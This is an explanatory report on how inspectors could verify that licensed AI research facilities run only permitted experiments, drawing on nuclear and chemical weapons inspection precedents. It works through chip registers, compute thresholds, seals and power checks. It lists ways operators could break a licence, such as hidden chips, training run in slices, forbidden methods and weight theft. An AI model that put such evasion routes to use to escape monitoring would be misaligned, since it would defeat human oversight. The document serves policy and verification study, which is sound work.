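# Inspecting compliance at licensed AI research facilities

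## What inspectors would have to confirm

Some proposals for controlling artificial intelligence would ban the development of general autonomous AI, meaning systems that can do most kinds of intellectual work and act on their own for long stretches, but would let a few licensed facilities continue to study it. No such regime exists. Each facility's licence would list the experiments that its operator, the company, university, government laboratory or other organisation running it, may carry out. An international body, the inspectorate, would check that the facility runs only those experiments.

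Inspectors would have to confirm that a facility ran only permitted experiments. An operator can easily show them a permitted experiment. Showing that no others were run is much harder, because the same machines can run a forbidden experiment and look exactly the same afterward.

A licence might, for example, allow an operator to train one model with up to 5 × 10²³ operations, using only methods from an approved list, to test whether a monitoring technique detects the model deceiving its users. It might also require the operator to keep the model on site and delete it after six months. Inspectors would have to check that the operator had complied with each of these terms.

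### Chips, operations and weights

Large AI systems run on specialised chips that do many multiplications in parallel. The usual standard for comparing them is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second at a common level of precision. An H100-equivalent is that much computing capacity, whatever chip supplies it. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses.

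Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, without changing the weights. A ban on large training runs can therefore still allow everyday use of existing AI.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, or train it further, on suitable chips anywhere. A copy of a model with 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

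### Two inspectorates that already exist

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, uses accounting, monitoring and inspection, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on their nuclear material. Each state declares what material it has and where it is. Inspectors count and measure it, and the agency relies on cameras and seals between visits. It has over 1,400 surveillance cameras and some 23,000 seals across more than 700 declared facilities. The agency cannot punish states, but its board can report them to the UN Security Council.

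The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has enforced the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. The treaty bans all chemical weapons for every member but lets members make small amounts of the banned agents in permitted laboratories, which makes it the closest legal precedent for a licensed AI facility. OPCW inspectors watched the destruction of every declared stockpile, the last of them in 2023, and they also visit ordinary chemical plants. Any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member state.

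The two bodies differ in whom they inspect. The IAEA's full safeguards apply to states without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept only the safeguards they volunteer for. The chemical treaty holds its most powerful members to the same terms as the rest. An AI inspectorate would need to follow the chemical treaty's approach, since the licensed facilities would probably be in the United States and China, the two states best able to turn an inspector away. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on access to AI models, describes the existing bodies' verification work as indispensable but notes that the agreements behind it are hard to enforce when great powers are at odds.

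### The 2025 draft agreement

The most detailed draft of a general prohibition is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full treaty text with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction. The draft targets superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how much training would produce superintelligence, so the draft limits the size of training runs instead.

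The times for 16 chips at the lowest and highest of the three thresholds come from the paper and assume fairly efficient use of the hardware. The other times follow by simple scaling.

| Size of run | Rule above this size | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of an already trained model | 73 days | 28 hours |
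| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years | 12 days |

The upper limit is strict enough that the draft would have forbidden DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft deliberately sets the limit low to account for better algorithms that get more out of each operation.

The part of the draft treaty that most resembles a licence covers training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which could go ahead under supervision. Before starting, the developer would have to hand over all the training code, give supervised access to all the training data and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause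 if the model showed worrying abilities.

Limits on training are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would therefore have to be in a declared facility that is open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would exceed the threshold by accident. Anyone using an undeclared cluster below it would need two years to complete a training run large enough to be banned. Scher and colleagues admit that the threshold will be hard to enforce. They think intelligence services can probably find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

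The draft also restricts research, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, by the estimate used in the paper. After three years at that rate, a run 27 times smaller would reach the same level, and a fixed FLOP limit would have lost most of its effect. The restrictions cover work on training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A research division would sort this work into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, is not restricted.

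The draft does not settle which experiments fall on which side of the boundary. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a workshop paper that uses the draft as a framework to study how governments could check compliance, deliberately leaves this open. That is reasonable for a study of methods, but a licensed facility would have to apply the boundary every day.

Scher and colleagues wrote their text for a near-total halt, perhaps lasting decades, and licensed research facilities are only a possible extension of it. The provision closest to licensing lets the technical body authorise exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and these can include runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under oversight. They also list a globally monitored AI development project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions.

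Extending the draft in this way would change the inspectors' job. Under a halt, a very large training run is itself the violation, so inspectors only have to find it. At a licensed facility, large runs would be routine, and inspectors would have to establish which run they were looking at. The facility's results would also be a hazard, because a training method discovered there could reduce the computation a violator elsewhere needs, even if no chip or model left the building.

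### Ways to break a licence

A facility could violate its licence in at least seven ways.

- It could hold chips that it never declared, or bring in extra ones later. Any estimate of what the site could have computed starts from the number of chips, so a wrong count spoils everything built on it.
- It could use more compute than the licence allows, for instance by letting an approved run continue past its ceiling.
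- It could carry out an undeclared run on declared chips, perhaps in slices between approved jobs. With 1,000 H100s, twelve days' worth of slices would add up to a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.
- It could declare a run and its size truthfully but train the model with a forbidden method.
- It could run an experiment outside its permitted class. Staff with a licence to test monitoring techniques might use the same model to search for better ways of training AI.
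- Someone could take weights off site, whether a thief, a disloyal employee or the operator itself.
- The operator, or the state behind it, could do related work at an undeclared site, drawing on the licensed facility's people and findings.

In principle, inspectors could find extra chips, excess compute and undeclared runs by counting chips and measuring their use. These checks can't reveal a banned algorithm, because a 10²³ FLOP run that uses one can occupy the same chips for the same time as a run with an approved algorithm. Inspectors would have to examine the code and confirm that it was the code that ran. Stolen weights and undeclared sites are even harder to detect, because the facility's own records could still be accurate.

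Engineers are already building tools to verify some of this. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of claims such tools might prove: that a set of chips does only inference, that the model in use is one that passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo is a hardware firm developing these tools, so it has a stake in the matter. All three claims are about what a machine did, so proving them would not show an inspector what an experiment was for.

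The gap grows once the model does the research. Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They set this problem aside because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through inference alone. That reason now looks outdated. By July 2026, the leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by their employees. If they are right, a facility could break its licence without training anything, by using a permitted model for forbidden research.

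### Where politics stands in late 2026

That statement, published on 28 July, is also the clearest sign of demand from inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories ask for the option of slowing down, but do not propose a ban, licences or an inspectorate.

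On 21 September, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks UN member states to look into founding an international body. Its tasks would be to write standards, make verification possible and bring governments together once AI reaches certain levels of ability. The Finnish text carried signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21 and noted that the United States and China had not signed. The request is weakly worded even for a statement of this kind, but this is the first time so many leaders have jointly raised the possibility of an international body to verify limits on AI.

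Later texts have not built on it. Nine states and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, including Britain, France and Japan, which were missing from the September list. The declaration, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, refers to the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" in areas including verification, and commits developers to support independent evaluation where appropriate. It does not create an inspectorate, and the United States and China again did not sign.

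In the United States, by contrast, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on 29 September to voluntary safety standards with independent audits, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". Under terms announced in December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. These audits fall far short of mandatory inspection, because the pledge is voluntary and each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

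China has put its diplomatic effort into a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. In July, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to found it, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). China says it will promote international co-operation and global governance. Discussion of countries checking each other's work is still mostly among researchers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two countries to examine what such checks could and could not achieve.

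Even people who want an inspectorate disagree about who should staff it. The 2025 draft gives American and Chinese inspectors each a veto over every supervised run, on the theory that neither country would trust anyone else's word. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 commentary from an Australian think tank, argues for inspectors from states that have no leading AI companies. An inspector from a country with such companies might go easy on them, or use the visit to learn a rival's methods. The risk of theft is serious at a licensed facility, where the work would be more advanced than anything allowed outside. A rival country's inspector would have the strongest motive to steal that work, but also the strongest motive to catch cheating.

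## How the chemical weapons ban inspects its permitted laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members make small amounts of banned agents, including sarin, a nerve agent that can kill within minutes. Defence laboratories need real agents to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes, and medical researchers use some of the same poisons. The treaty's negotiators therefore had to let a few sites do work that is illegal everywhere else, and find a way to check that those sites did only what the treaty permits.

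The treaty sorts the chemicals that inspectors monitor into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous, including sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin. The grounds for putting a chemical there include toxicity that would make it usable as a weapon and "little or no use" for permitted purposes, according to *Annexure on Chemicals*, a copy of the listing rules from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some ordinary uses, many of them ingredients for nerve agents, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

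### What a state may make

The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals are in Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has the full text. A member state may make, hold or use these chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons, and only in types and amounts that can be justified for such work. It may never hold more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, or acquire more than one tonne in any year, whether by making them, importing them or taking them from old weapons stocks.

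Within that national total, the treaty allows four kinds of site.

| Site | Number per state | Limit on production | Declared and inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | One | The national limit of one tonne | Yes |
| Facility for protective work | One | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Research, medical or pharmaceutical facility | No fixed number | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratory | No fixed number | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

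The treaty also limits the equipment at the single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously. A government cheating there would have to make its agent batch by batch, or bring in bigger equipment that an inspector could see.

Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year do not have to declare their work to the OPCW and are not inspected. This spares university chemists paperwork, but Part VI does not limit how many such laboratories a country may have. The exemption does not cover protective work, so a defence laboratory that makes even one gram of sarin to test a filter must do so at a declared site.

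A state may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, for the same permitted purposes, and both governments must notify the OPCW 30 days ahead. The recipient may not pass them on to a third country. The only exception to the 30-day rule is for 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, sent for medical or diagnostic use. In that case, the governments must notify the OPCW by the time of the transfer.

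Members have declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons since the treaty took effect, so one tonne is tiny by military standards. It is still dangerous, since a Japanese sect killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a few litres of impure sarin. The one-tonne ceiling stops a government from preparing for chemical war under the cover of research, while the laboratory's own security has to prevent theft.

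### From declaration to sample

At least 180 days before a new facility opens, the state must send the OPCW the facility's exact location, a technical description, an inventory of equipment and detailed diagrams. It must give the same notice of any planned change.

After that, the state files two declarations a year. The first, due at least 90 days before the year begins, lists each chemical the facility expects to make, the amount and the purpose. The second, due within 90 days after the year ends, reports the amounts made, used, shipped and stored, the purposes, and the listed ingredients used in production. The single small-scale facility must also report its production methods.

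Inspectors then make an initial visit to compare the building with its description, including the size of the reaction vessels. The state and the OPCW must also conclude a facility agreement, based on a standard model, that sets out detailed inspection procedures for the site. For a new facility, they must conclude the agreement before work begins. This gives the inspectorate some leverage, because a government that wants to open its laboratory has a reason to settle the terms quickly.

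On later visits, the inspectors check the records against the stock. Suppose a laboratory began the year with 200 grams of sarin, made 500, used 350 to test gas-mask filters and shipped 50 to another site. It should have 300 grams left, and inspectors can weigh what is there. They can also check recorded production against the ingredients used. If the laboratory used enough ingredients to make 900 grams but recorded making only 500, it would have to explain the difference.

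Inspectors can also ask for samples. Usually the site's staff take them while the inspectors watch, and the inspectors analyse them on the spot if they can. Samples that leave the country go to at least two laboratories approved by the OPCW. Sampling matters most at the smaller declared facilities, where the treaty requires inspectors to confirm that nobody has made undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. UK government (2016) guidance for companies describes the aim of an inspection more generally, as verifying that the site's declaration is accurate and its activities are consistent with the treaty.

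Sampling works because chemicals leave traces. In August 2025, eight months after Syria's government fell, a sample from an undeclared site there tested positive for a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). AI chips, by contrast, hold no trace of a past training run once an operator has wiped the memory, so inspectors would depend on records made during the run.

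### How often inspectors come

The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states that declared planned activities at Schedule 1 facilities for 2026, including the United States, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan and Iran. Russia is not on the list. It filed a declaration about transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2024, but none for a Schedule 1 facility.

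The OPCW (2025) recorded that 21 of these 24 governments filed their 2026 plans by the October deadline, and the other three filed within about five weeks of it. But Serbia filed its report on 2024 in July 2025, almost four months late.

In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 inspections of industry and laboratories in 39 countries. Only 11 were at Schedule 1 facilities, while 130 were at ordinary chemical plants that make none of the listed chemicals but could perhaps be adapted to make them. There are at least 24 Schedule 1 facilities, so at 11 visits a year inspectors reach the average one less than once every two years. The treaty bases the frequency of inspections on the risk posed by the chemicals, the site and the work, rather than setting a fixed interval. It also allows monitoring by instruments installed at the facility.

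Members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The OPCW (2025) budget sets aside about €33 million of its €83 million total for verification in 2026, and notes that 32 members were behind on their payments. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW from completing that year's plan.

### How intended use decides what is legal

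The schedules determine what a state has to declare, not what counts as a chemical weapon. Under Article II of the treaty, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and amount fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes in the treaty text published by NACWC include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against toxic chemicals. Police may also use tear gas for riot control.

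The same substance can be legal for one use and banned for another. Chlorine purifies drinking water, and it became a chemical weapon when the Syrian air force dropped it on people. CS, a common tear gas, is legal for police but illegal as a method of warfare, and the OPCW confirmed that samples from the battlefield in Ukraine contained it.

In February 2026, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been killed with epibatidine. This poison comes from a South American frog, and chemists have made it in laboratories since the 1990s while looking for new painkillers. It is on none of the three schedules, but the Director-General replied that the ban covers any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity, whether the chemical is natural or synthetic.

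Under the purpose test, nobody can escape the ban by inventing a poison that is missing from the list. An AI treaty would need something similar, since an operator could otherwise evade the rules by renaming a forbidden training method or altering it slightly. But inspectors cannot observe intentions, so in practice they infer them from quantities. Under the treaty, inspectors at the smaller declared facilities check that the amounts are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". Five kilograms of VX would be hard to explain at a laboratory that tests twenty filters a year. The size of a training run is much weaker evidence of what the operator wanted it for.

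### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the treaty in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, weeks after the sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and named 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026). By mid-2014 the declared chemicals had left the country for destruction.

The OPCW's analysts soon found inconsistencies in Syria's declaration. They have since identified 26 issues, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared. By March 2026 they had resolved only seven.

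The OPCW also tried inspecting the same sites repeatedly. In November 2016 its Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, ordered inspections twice a year at the Barzah and Jamrayah sites of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the government body behind Syria's chemical weapons. After the second round, in November 2017, inspectors reported no listed chemicals in their samples and no activity that broke the treaty. Five months later, American, British and French missiles destroyed the Barzah site, which the United States called a centre of chemical weapons research. When inspectors returned in late 2018, a sample from Barzah contained a Schedule 2 chemical, whose presence the Assad government never explained to the OPCW's satisfaction.

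Barzah is probably the closest case on record to the repeated inspection of a suspect research laboratory, and it is not very encouraging. Two rounds of visits produced a clean report, which three governments evidently did not believe. Sampling eventually found a Schedule 2 chemical, which was suspicious but could have had an innocent use. Without a credible explanation from the host, inspectors could neither clear the site nor prove a violation.

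The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, after the organisation found that the country's air force had used sarin and chlorine. Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapon materials* calls the suspension unprecedented. It still did not lead Syria to declare its chemical weapons honestly.

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to cooperate. Inspectors visited a dozen sites in March and April 2025, including important facilities of the research centre, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). The inspectors now think more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme, about four times as many as Syria originally named. In January 2026 the new authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000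 pages of documents.

*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) describes a significant cache of undeclared weapons and documents found in May 2026. Syrian teams working with the inspectors found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin, according to a report carried by the radio station Hit 96.7. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, and Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* adds that some of the bombs matched those dropped in two attacks in 2017. Syria then declared another production facility, two storage facilities and a newly discovered nerve-agent ingredient, according to Al-Monitor's (2026) report from a UN briefing. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

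The OPCW (2025) had already concluded that the Assad government "continuously, but unsuccessfully, tried to mislead" it about the size of the programme. The inspectors did see through the declaration, and they deserve credit for refusing to close the file for over a decade. But "unsuccessfully" is too generous, because the government kept its bombs until it lost power.

Even a cooperative host can lose evidence. In August 2025, experts from Syria's old chemical weapons programme told inspectors that a military base near Aleppo held 75 undeclared cylinders, which might count as chemical weapons. The OPCW advised Syria to keep the cylinders where they were, and both sides put off the visit because the area was unsafe. When the team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said that someone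 had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, the inspectors found some parts that may have come from the cylinders. They could not confirm the officials' account because they had no seal or camera at the base.

### Russia and the Novichok agents

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok family of nerve agents from the 1970s, in a secret programme that the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov exposed in 1992. When Russia joined the treaty in 1997, it declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the largest stockpile in the world, but not the Novichok programme. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. Less than six months later, someone used a Novichok agent to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence.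 Russia denies involvement and denies ever having had such a programme.

The 2017 confirmation was accurate. Inspectors had watched the destruction of the stockpile they knew about, but their work at those plants gave them no information about a research programme elsewhere. This is a serious warning for AI, because the work most worth hiding would be research, which takes up much less room than a stockpile.

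The case also exposed a gap between the purpose test and the schedules. Using a Novichok agent as a weapon was always illegal, but Schedule 1 did not list these agents in 2018, so the duties to declare production and admit inspectors did not cover them. In 2019 members added three families of chemicals and one single chemical to the list, including Novichok agents. This was the first change since the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The new entries came into force on 7 June 2020, 27 months after Salisbury. Later that year the OPCW found traces of a related nerve agent, which was not on the amended list, in samples from Navalny after his first poisoning.

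An AI inspectorate would have the same trouble with any list of banned or approved methods, and a 27-month delay would be far worse in a field where a method can go from idea to common use within weeks. The whitelist in the 2025 draft agreement would partly avoid this, since a new technique stays forbidden until someone approves it, but honest researchers would have to wait for that approval.

### The inspection nobody has requested

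The treaty addresses undeclared programmes through challenge inspections. These can cover any site in a member's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. Within 36 hours of their landing, it must bring them to the edge of the site and let them monitor what leaves. It can negotiate over what they see inside, but must give them some access within 108 hours of landing.

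No member has requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997, and the Director-General's account of the organisation's work in March 2026 mentions none.

Governments seldom explain inaction, so the reasons are partly guesswork. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state used those days to clean up, that state can claim it has been cleared. It can also respond by demanding an inspection of the accuser's laboratories.

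States also have less confrontational options. After the Salisbury poisonings, Britain invited OPCW experts to Britain to confirm its findings and did not ask for a search in Russia. Ukraine has received three such technical visits. In Syria, the Council's 2013 decision already let inspectors visit any site that another member linked to the weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. Inspectors therefore had a stronger legal right of access in Syria than almost anywhere else, but the Assad government still hid its bombs from them.

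Supporters of challenge inspections argue that the mere possibility of one deters cheating. That may be true, but it is very hard to test, and it becomes less plausible each time a serious accusation leads to no request for one. In March 2026 the Director-General described allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war as a serious concern. He reminded members that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative" and that the decision was up to members. An AI treaty that let only governments start a special inspection would probably meet the same reluctance.

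### What an AI licence could copy

The one-tonne limit works because a stock of chemicals is finite and gets used up. Someone who steals ten grams of VX needs a laboratory to make more, whereas a thief with a model's weights can run as many copies as their chips allow. Limiting the number of models at a licensed facility would therefore do little to reduce the danger.

A ceiling on training compute limits how capable each model can become, which is more like limiting how poisonous a chemical may be than how much of it a laboratory may keep. To make a facility as safe as the one-tonne limit makes a chemical laboratory, the ceiling would have to be low enough that the world could tolerate a leak of the facility's best model. But a facility licensed to study systems too dangerous for everyone else can hardly work under such a ceiling. Protecting weights and research results would therefore have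 to provide most of the safety that small quantities provide in chemistry.

Research results might be the harder of the two to protect. Mirzayanov published the chemical structures of several Novichok agents in a 2008 book, and inspectors could not take them back. But anyone who wants to make one still needs ingredients, equipment and a skilled chemist willing to risk being poisoned. A better AI training method may fit into a few pages of code, and anyone with enough chips could use it the same day.

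The limits on equipment apply better to AI facilities. A cap on the number of chips, like the cap on reaction vessels, restricts what a site could do between inspections. But if inspectors came once every two years, a facility with 1,000 H100s could complete about 60 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP between visits, at 12 days each. The OPCW's pace is tolerable because a chemical laboratory can't produce a military stockpile in 500 litres of glassware without leaving traces. An AI facility would need nearly continuous monitoring.

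The yearly list of planned work would also need to change. A chemical laboratory can say in October how much sarin it will need next year, but AI researchers often choose an experiment because of what the last one showed. An inspectorate that required a fixed annual plan would have to handle amendments every week. Approving experiments one at a time, as the 2025 draft does for supervised training runs, suits the research better but requires many more staff.

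The treaty's strictness about protective work is also worth copying. Its exemption for tiny amounts covers medical research but not defence laboratories, because they work on the agents as weapons, even though their stated aim is to save people from chemical weapons. Safety research on dangerous AI models similarly has a good purpose but may require building or provoking the behaviour that the ban exists to prevent. A licence that exempted small experiments because they were for safety would remove checks that the chemical treaty keeps for comparable work.

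## Declaring the facility and keeping track of its chips

An inspectorate can watch a facility closely only if it knows what the building holds. The IAEA learns this at nuclear sites in a fixed order. First the operator describes the site on a form, then inspectors compare the form with the building, and finally the agency and the government agree in writing where inspectors may measure and what equipment they may install. A licensed AI facility could follow the same order, with chips in place of uranium. In its *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements, MIRI, the institute behind the 2025 draft, also lists finding the chips before checking what they are doing.

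### What the operator declares

The IAEA's design information questionnaire covers the plant's purpose and capacity, the building's layout, the route nuclear material takes through it, and how staff measure and record that material. Inspectors then walk through the plant. NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, says they do this to confirm that the information is correct and complete and that nobody has misused the facility.

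Inspectors start these checks during construction. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes such visits to a Japanese fuel plant, whose main building should be complete by March 2028, and to a repository for spent fuel in Finland. Pipes are hard to trace once builders have poured concrete around them. For the same reason, inspectors at a data centre would want to see the cable ducts before anyone covers them.

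States must declare a nuclear facility before it holds any nuclear material. In June 2011 the IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its obligations for building an undeclared reactor at Dair Alzour and failing to provide design information, according to the agency's annual report for 2024. An AI treaty should copy this rule. An undeclared hall with power and cooling for 10,000 chips would then be a violation even while empty, and inspectors would have months to find it before the chips arrived.

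Design information also goes out of date. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) asked Iran for new questionnaires covering the affected facilities. Data centres change even in normal operation, because operators replace whole racks of machines when better chips come out.

For a licensed AI facility, the declaration might have seven parts.

| The operator declares | Inspectors compare it with | A mismatch could mean |
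|---|---|---|
| Floor plan | Every room, including basements and outbuildings | A hidden hall |
| Power feeds | Transformers, cables and generators | Capacity for undeclared chips |
| Network diagram | The actual cables and switches | A link to chips elsewhere, or a way out for weights |
| Chip register with serial numbers | Chips in the racks and the storeroom | Missing, extra or substituted chips |
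| Storage devices | Drives in the servers, cupboards and offices | Unrecorded copies of weights |
| Staff list | Entry records and interviews | People working on something undeclared |
| Experiment schedule | The jobs on the machines | An unlicensed experiment |

Power use is a useful check because it is hard to hide. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 10,000 chips need roughly 13 megawatts before cooling. If the site has a 20-megawatt connection, it could run several thousand more chips. Operators often build with room to grow, so the extra capacity may be legitimate, but inspectors would know what to ask and which rooms to look at again.

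Inspectors can tolerate a small error in the floor plan but not in the network diagram, because one unrecorded cable could be enough for someone to steal a model's weights. Scher and colleagues treat chips in separate places as a single cluster if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second. At that speed, the 400-gigabyte set of weights described earlier could be copied out of the building in just over two minutes.

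### Agreeing where to measure

In nuclear practice, the facility agreement is called a facility attachment. It divides the plant into zones with separate accounts. It also lists the points where inspectors can measure material, whether moving or in storage, and the equipment they will use. At an AI facility, the zones might be the data hall, the spares store, the repair bench and the loading dock. Inspectors would measure at the doors, the power feeds and the network links.

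Operators find it much easier to provide for this equipment before they build. Canada's CANDU reactors take in new fuel while running, so inspectors cannot reach the fuel until it arrives in the storage pond. Whitlock recounts that Canadian researchers began working on the problem in the late 1970s, and that the standard reactor design came to include monitors that count the fuel bundles as they leave the reactor. A new AI facility could likewise include sealed power meters and cabinets for monitoring equipment on its main network links.

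An existing data centre would need refitting, which takes longer than one might expect. Even with Canada, one of its most cooperative members, the IAEA was still discussing in 2025 what equipment to add at some sites and who should pay for it. An AI treaty should therefore not let an operator start work before the equipment is settled. It should follow the chemical treaty, which requires a new laboratory to have its agreement in place before it opens.

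These documents would also help a thief. The START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union put its site diagrams and coordinates in a separate classified agreement, and an AI facility's floor plan would need similar protection.

### The chip register

Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days from the treaty's start to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, bring it into a declared facility and file a register. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available, and the hardware that connects them. The state would have to update the register at least every 90 days.

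Anyone moving chips, even within one country, would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Inspectors could watch the move. For a shipment abroad, both governments and the treaty's technical body would agree on the route, custody and receipt. In an emergency, an operator could move the chips first and report it as soon as practicable, and inspectors would then check that the move had happened as reported.

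The draft counts a dead, surplus or retired chip as working until inspectors have supervised its destruction and the technical body has a certificate. Nobody may resell the chip's parts without permission. Without these rules, an operator could report 50 working chips as broken and send them somewhere else.

The first register would be the least reliable, because it would depend on how well each state could find chips that companies had bought before tracking began. For later chips, the draft provides an independent check. Inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication through testing, packaging, assembly and sale to installation, so every chip on a factory's list should also appear on some facility's register. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production.

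Ninety days between updates is too long for a licensed facility, though it may be reasonable for a national census. Suppose 5 percent of the facility's 10,000 chips fail each year. Technicians would replace about ten a week, and after 90 days more than 120 entries in the register would be out of date. The operator would need to log each replacement the same day. It would also need a sealed stock of registered spares on site, since a researcher whose server has failed can't wait 14 days for a delivery.

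### Seals and cameras

Seals and cameras let inspectors rely on an earlier count instead of repeating it. An inspection seal is a tag designed to show evidence if anyone opens and refits it, though it does little to keep people out. The IAEA's traditional type is a metal cap over the ends of a wire, with unique marks inside. Inspectors cut it off and send it to headquarters, where staff compare the marks with an earlier record. The agency is gradually replacing it with a type that inspectors can check on the spot. It also uses electronic seals that record each opening, and had installed its newest model at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025.

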